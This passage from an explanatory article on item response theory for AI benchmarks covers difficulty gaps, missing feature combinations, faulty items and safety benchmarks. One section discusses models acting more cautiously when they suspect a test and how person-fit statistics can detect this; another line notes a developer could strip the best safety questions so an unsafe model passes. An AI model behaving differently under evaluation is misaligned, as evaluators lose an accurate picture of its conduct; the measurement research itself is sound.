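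Judge errors don't fully explain the difficulty of safety items. In the MultiJail study, disagreement between judges correlated only weakly with the size of the prompt-language gaps (about 0.10). The test items can also be flawed. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using one's credit card, yet the benchmark counts a refusal of that request as safe.

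### Models that suspect a test

If a model behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test, harmful requests will look easier in the benchmark than they are in ordinary use. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives an idea of how large this effect could be. It told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Their estimated ability on harmful requests rose by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of refusal from 50% to 84% on an item with discrimination 1. Because the prompt asked for caution, this doesn't show how much models change their behavior when they merely suspect a test.

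If suspecting a test made models equally more cautious on every item, it would change their abilities but not the relative difficulty of the items. The greater risk for a feature model is that some items look more like test questions than others. For example, very explicit requests might make a model suspicious, and a researcher could mistakenly conclude that explicit harm is easy to recognize.

The same study tested whether such behavior could be detected with a person-fit statistic, which measures how unusual a model's pattern of successes and failures is, given its ability and the items' difficulties. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged at least 80% of the runs in which models were extra cautious only on some items. But if most models are extra cautious on the same items, the estimated difficulties will already include the effect, and the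 pattern won't look unusual. Researchers could check for this by putting the same request in a bare benchmark prompt and in a realistic conversation, then comparing refusal rates.

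## How can a difficulty model show what a set of tests leaves out?

A difficulty model places items on a difficulty scale and records what each one requires, so it can help find three kinds of gap in a set of tests. The tests may have no items at some levels of difficulty, no items that combine certain features, or items that hardly require an ability the designers say the tests measure.

### Levels of difficulty with no items

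Abilities and difficulties are on the same scale, so a single chart can show both. Psychometricians call this kind of chart an item-person map, or Wright map. This one shows three invented models beside the five museum queries.

| Position on the scale | Models | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | Model A (4.5) | |
| 3 to 4 | Model B (3.5) | |
| 2 to 3 | | How much longer is it open on Saturday than on Monday? (2.7) |
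| 1 to 2 | | For how long is it open on Monday? (1.5) |
| 0 to 1 | Model C (0.5) | For how long is it open on Saturday? (0.9); When does it open and close on Saturday? (0.0) |
| −1 to 0 | | When does the museum open on Saturday? (−0.6) |

No query is hard enough to separate models A and B well. They would average about 4.8 and 4.5 out of 5, although their abilities differ by a full unit.

Test information measures how much such a gap matters. It is the sum of each item's information, which in the Rasch model is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer, because every discrimination is 1. An item contributes most, 0.25, when its difficulty equals the AI model's ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

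Model C's chances on the five queries are 0.75, 0.62, 0.40, 0.27 and 0.10, so the information about C is 0.187 + 0.235 + 0.240 + 0.197 + 0.090, or about 0.95. The information about model A is 0.21, so measuring A as precisely as C would take about four and a half times as many queries of this kind. One new query of difficulty 4 would add 0.235 for model A, more than the existing five combined.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) notes that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 score within 4 percentage points of each other on the mathematics test MATH-500. On one of the paper's own proof-writing tasks, the same three models score between 35% and 94%. The paper also presents Wright maps for its tasks. Some of the tasks, which no model can yet solve, provide little information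 now but could be used to measure better models later.

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, simulated test-takers took adaptive versions of the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. When the software could choose from 5,236 questions, 31 were enough to reach a reliability of 0.95. With a small bank of questions, the software never reached that level because it ran out of questions whose difficulty was close to each test-taker's ability.

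Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, looked for gaps in the item difficulties of 25 benchmarks. They estimated the difficulties with Rasch models, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and measured each benchmark's longest stretch with no items. In eight benchmarks, this gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. The largest gap was 0.217, in AMC23, a set of 40 school competition problems. Three sets of 30 problems from another competition, AIME, had gaps of 0.119 to 0.179.

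Small benchmarks are bound to have gaps. Thirty difficulties drawn uniformly at random would have a longest gap of about 0.13 on average, so the AIME figures are unremarkable for tests of that size. HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items, has a longest gap of 0.165, much larger than the 0.035 or so expected for that many items.

Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on items whose difficulties fall inside a gap in the benchmark, the benchmark may not detect the improvement however many times one runs it. Such an improvement can't happen under the Rasch model they used to place the items, where greater ability raises the chance of success on every item. For example, raising ability from 0 to 1 raises the chance of success on an item of difficulty 2 from 0.12 to 0.27. A moderate gap also reduces information only slightly. For a model in the middle of a gap two units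 wide, an item at either edge still contributes 0.20, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

A model could still make progress that a benchmark misses, for example by learning a technique that none of the items require. The benchmark would then need items that require the technique, and adding other items of the same difficulty wouldn't help.

### Combinations of features with no items

Researchers can find missing combinations of features by counting how many items have each combination. Suppose a benchmark has 150 items, each labeled with its input length and the number of reasoning steps its query requires. The difficulties in this example are invented averages.

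| | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Short input | 60 items, difficulty −1.0 | 40 items, difficulty 0.5 |
| Long input | 50 items, difficulty −0.2 | No items |

The benchmark contains long inputs and it contains queries with several steps, so separate counts of each would reveal nothing wrong. The gap appears only when one crosses them. Coding long inputs and several steps as 1, the difficulty model is:

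difficulty = −1.0 + 0.8 × long + 1.5 × several steps + interaction × long × several steps

In every item of this benchmark, at least one of the two codes is 0, so the last term is always 0. An interaction of 0, 1.5 or any other number would therefore fit the answers equally well. Testing more models wouldn't help estimate it, just as it wouldn't help separate the effects of two features that always occur together.

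If software drops the interaction, the difficulty model predicts a difficulty of 1.3 for a long input with several steps. If the true interaction were 1.5, the difficulty would be 2.8, and an AI model of ability 1.5 would have a 0.21 chance of success instead of the predicted 0.55. The prediction of 1.3 is an extrapolation, and a good fit to the other three cells is not evidence that it is right.

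*NovelHopQA* shows how large such an error can be. When models saw only the paragraphs needed to answer a question, their accuracy was barely lower on questions that needed four paragraphs than on questions that needed one. Someone who assumed an equally small drop for 64,000-token excerpts would have predicted about 85% accuracy on the four-paragraph questions, but the actual figure was 73.8%.

Estimating the interaction precisely takes more than one item in the empty cell. If items vary around their predicted difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.8, the estimate would have a standard error of at least 0.82 with one item and about 0.32 with ten.

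A benchmark with the same gap can miss a safety failure. Suppose it contains harmless requests in both short prompts and long documents, but harmful requests only in short prompts. The chances of refusal below are invented.

| Request | Prompt | Items | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Short | 200 | 5% |
| Harmless | Long | 200 | 6% |
| Harmful | Short | 300 | 88% |
| Harmful | Long | 0 | 90% if the effects add up, 31% with an interaction of −3 |

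Length barely affects refusals of harmless requests, so a difficulty model with no interaction between length and harmfulness predicts that it barely affects refusals of harmful ones. But a long document might distract an AI model from a harmful instruction, and no item in the benchmark tests this. HarmBench's contextual requests come closer, though they ask for different things from its direct requests, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of length. A cleaner test would put the same harmful request in a short prompt and in a long document.

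Most benchmarks can't fill every cell. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so a benchmark of 500 items must leave more than half of them empty. Checking the features two at a time is more practical, since ten features then need only 45 small tables with 180 cells in total. Some empty cells don't matter, because the combination is impossible or nobody would ask for it.

ADeLe rates items on 18 scales with six levels each, which allows about 100 trillion combinations. Its collection has 16,108 items, so it covers only a tiny fraction of them. Zhou and colleagues say this is one reason their predictions were less accurate on new benchmarks. Many of the 20 benchmarks contain combinations of demands that the others lack, so leaving one out of training often leaves out its combinations too. The researchers expect that covering the combinations better would make predictions as accurate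 for new benchmarks as for familiar ones, but they haven't tested this.

### Abilities that the items hardly demand

A benchmark's name and description aren't reliable guides to what its items require. Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to draw a demand profile of each benchmark in ADeLe, showing how many of its items fall at each level of each scale. They checked whether each benchmark was sensitive, meaning that its items cover a wide range of levels of the ability its designers wanted to measure, and specific, meaning that its items demand little else.

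The Civil Service Examination questions in the AGIEval collection are supposed to test logical reasoning, but they turned out to also require a good deal of nearly every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. LiveBench's reasoning questions had a similar problem. A model could do badly on either set because it lacks knowledge, even if its logic is sound.

Three tests of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, covered too narrow a range of demands to separate models of different ability. However, none of the 18 scales measures reasoning about time itself, so this judgement depends on related scales.

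The profiles also show what the whole collection lacks. Most benchmarks had a level of 0 for spatial reasoning and for modelling what other people think, and the results for the latter depend on only about 300 items. Demands for verbal expression were also low, partly because Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with definite answers, which rarely require a model to write at length.

Researchers can also infer what a benchmark measures from AI models' answers, without rating any items. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, fits a multidimensional item response model to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The item response model estimates several abilities for each AI model and how strongly each item depends on each ability.

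The researchers didn't tell the software what any benchmark was for. It found two main abilities, which they identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how each ability correlates with the models' scores on some of the benchmarks. (The published safety correlations are negative for benchmarks that Ai2 says measure safety well, presumably because the direction of an inferred scale is arbitrary, so their signs are reversed here.)

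| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but scores on it mostly followed reasoning ability. One question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of which is which before any age bias can affect its answer. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that lack it, so models that reasoned better scored lower. An average of scores on these two benchmarks and HarmBench would be hard to interpret.

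The BBQ result may not hold for newer models, because the 100 models studied were all released by March 2025. If current models can all follow the questions, the remaining differences in their scores could come mainly from bias.

ADeLe and BenchMIRT can reveal different gaps. An ability that no item requires has no effect on the answers, so BenchMIRT can't discover that it is missing. The two abilities BenchMIRT found are unsurprising for a collection of six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. ADeLe can show that an ability is missing by rating the demand for it as zero, but only if the ability is on its list. BenchMIRT, like Stewart and colleagues, found from the answers that HarmBench's copyright questions measure something different from the benchmark's other questions, which ADeLe's ratings would not have revealed.

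### Writing items to fill the gaps

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* describes a generator that writes questions of a chosen difficulty. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on existing questions, each labelled with a description of its dataset and a difficulty predicted from its embedding. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for questions whose predicted difficulty was close to a target. For each question, the generator writes 64 candidates and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. The average error was 0.12 on the training data and 0.15 on the test data, about a tenth of the error after the first stage alone.

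These errors are distances from a predicted difficulty, not a measured one. A question could have a predicted difficulty of 2 because the predictor is wrong about it, and picking the best of 64 candidates makes choosing such a question more likely.

The researchers gave 2,000 generated AIR-Bench questions to 35 real models. For the eight models held out for testing, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with those estimated from the original questions. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.96. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the new questions rank models in the same order as the originals, not that each question has the intended difficulty.

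BenchFill, a method by Sun and colleagues, instead measures the difficulty of each new item. It sets a target difficulty in the middle of a gap and picks four existing items close to it. A language model rewrites each item four times, and other language models with known abilities answer the new versions. BenchFill estimates each version's difficulty from those answers and starts the next round from the versions closest to the target, for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.4 checks the reference answers, and people review the final items.

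On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Placing three items perfectly would have reduced it by 35%, and rewriting items chosen without regard to their difficulty reduced it by 18%. The added items' measured difficulties were on average only 0.005 of the scale from their targets. Their true difficulties are probably further away, because picking the closest of many noisy measurements tends to select items whose errors moved them towards the target. Even if 12 models answered an item 32 times each, its difficulty would still have a standard error of at least 0.10 units, which is 0.01 of the scale for a benchmark spanning 10 units.

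Neither method controls which features an item has. BenchFill is designed to preserve a benchmark's format and style, so it could fill a gap in AIME with a slightly longer algebra problem without adding a missing combination of features.

The edits that Cui and colleagues used to test their statements instead let a writer choose which feature to change, but not the exact difficulty that results. To fill the empty cell in the earlier example, the writer could embed the input of a short item with several steps in a longer document, or change the query of a long item so that it requires several steps. Doing both would help separate the effect of combining length with several steps from the quirks of the original items. The writer could then measure the new items' difficulty and use BenchFill's search to adjust the items without changing their codes.

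Ai2 warns that a developer could also use estimates of which items are most informative to remove the best safety questions and produce an evaluation that an unsafe model would pass.

### Items that are hard because they are faulty

An item that is much harder than its coded features predict has a large positive residual. Either nobody coded a feature that makes it hard, or the item is flawed.

Cui and colleagues found that 1% of GSM8K questions had wrong reference answers. These questions were about 3.7 units harder than the rest, but their test set probably included only two of them.

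A wrong reference answer can therefore produce a very large residual, but so can ordinary prediction errors. Suppose 1% of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, or about 13, have wrong reference answers. Suppose also that their residuals average 3.7, that those of sound questions average zero, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 1.44, the typical error of Cui and colleagues' predictions. Flagging every question with a residual above 3.7 would then catch about seven faulty questions and seven sound ones. A reviewer could easily check those 14 questions but would miss about half of the faulty ones.

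The pattern of answers across models is better evidence of whether a question is hard or flawed. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a question that is merely hard. If the reference answer is wrong, strong models may do worse, because they are more likely to give the right answer and lose credit for it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flags questions on which success has an unusually low or negative correlation with success on the rest of the test. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had clear flaws.

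They tested the method on 997 GSM8K questions, of which earlier reviewers had judged 88 invalid. That is about 9%, much more than 1%, partly because it includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers. Correcting the benchmark changed the ranking of models considerably, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from third-lowest to second place.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a model with four parameters for each item:

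P = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

The floor allows for guessing, and the ceiling is the chance that even an extremely able model will match the reference answer. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, with the ceiling set to 1 and then to 0. If the ceiling of 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the reference, and they flag the item for review. They applied this method to 114 AI models and nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items with the strongest evidence of error, 95% had wrong reference answers.

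GPT-5.4 made the final judgement on each item, based on several strong models' opinions, so a mistake shared by strong models could have caused an item to be wrongly flagged and then wrongly confirmed. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the reference answer, did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200.

Flags also depend on which models are tested. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) flagged items on which stronger models unexpectedly did worse than weaker ones. It flagged 3.8% of GSM8K's items using six Qwen2.5 models, 8.9% using six Qwen3 models, and 28.1% using six models from several families. Models from different families have different strengths, so a sound item can be easier for a model that is weaker overall. In a collection of safety tests, sound items that reward answering harmless requests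 could look faulty alongside items that reward refusing harmful ones.

If an item has a large residual but strong models still do better on it than weak ones, it probably has a feature that the coders missed. If strong models do worse, the reference answer should be checked first. Faulty items can also distort the item-person map, because a question on which every model is wrongly marked as failing appears at the top of the difficulty scale. Removing it may show that the benchmark has no sound items at that level.

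### Features that nobody coded

This method's main limit is that it can't find gaps in a feature nobody coded. If every item is in English and the feature matrix has no column for language, no empty cell will show that other languages are missing. The answers won't reveal the gap either, because the effect of a feature that is the same for every item is included in the difficulty model's constant term.

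Researchers have a better chance of finding a missing feature if it varies among the existing items. If the feature makes items harder, the items that have it will tend to be harder than predicted, which gives them positive residuals. Cui and colleagues' method for comparing hard and easy questions could be applied to residuals instead. A language model could compare items that were much harder than predicted with items that were much easier than predicted, and propose features that are missing from the feature matrix.

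Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look for missing topics without first listing them. They run the benchmark items through a language model and use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of "concepts", each with an automatically written description. They then measure how strongly each concept responds to the items. A concept that hardly responds to any item is probably missing from the benchmark.

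An analysis of ten benchmarks using Llama 3.1 8B found 314 missing concepts, about 1% of the total. These included explaining why the assistant needs more information and complying with regulations. Separate analyses found that MMLU, a general knowledge test, had no questions on the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that SWE-bench had little on compilers or computer security.

This is only a partial solution. The method can't find a concept that the language model doesn't represent, and a concept may activate because of a word in an item, even if answering the item doesn't require knowing the concept. Most of the descriptions Bohacek and colleagues report are of topics and kinds of behaviour, not structural features such as how many scattered facts a query requires. They also point out that a model may score badly on a concept just because the concept occurs in hard questions.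 An explanatory difficulty model could correct for this by comparing the tested model's score with the score expected from the questions' other features.

Researchers could also find gaps by comparing a benchmark with real use. They could take a sample of requests that people send to AI models, code them for the same features as the benchmark, and look for combinations of features that are common in the requests but absent from the benchmark. If some requests are hard to describe with the existing features, the feature matrix may need new columns.
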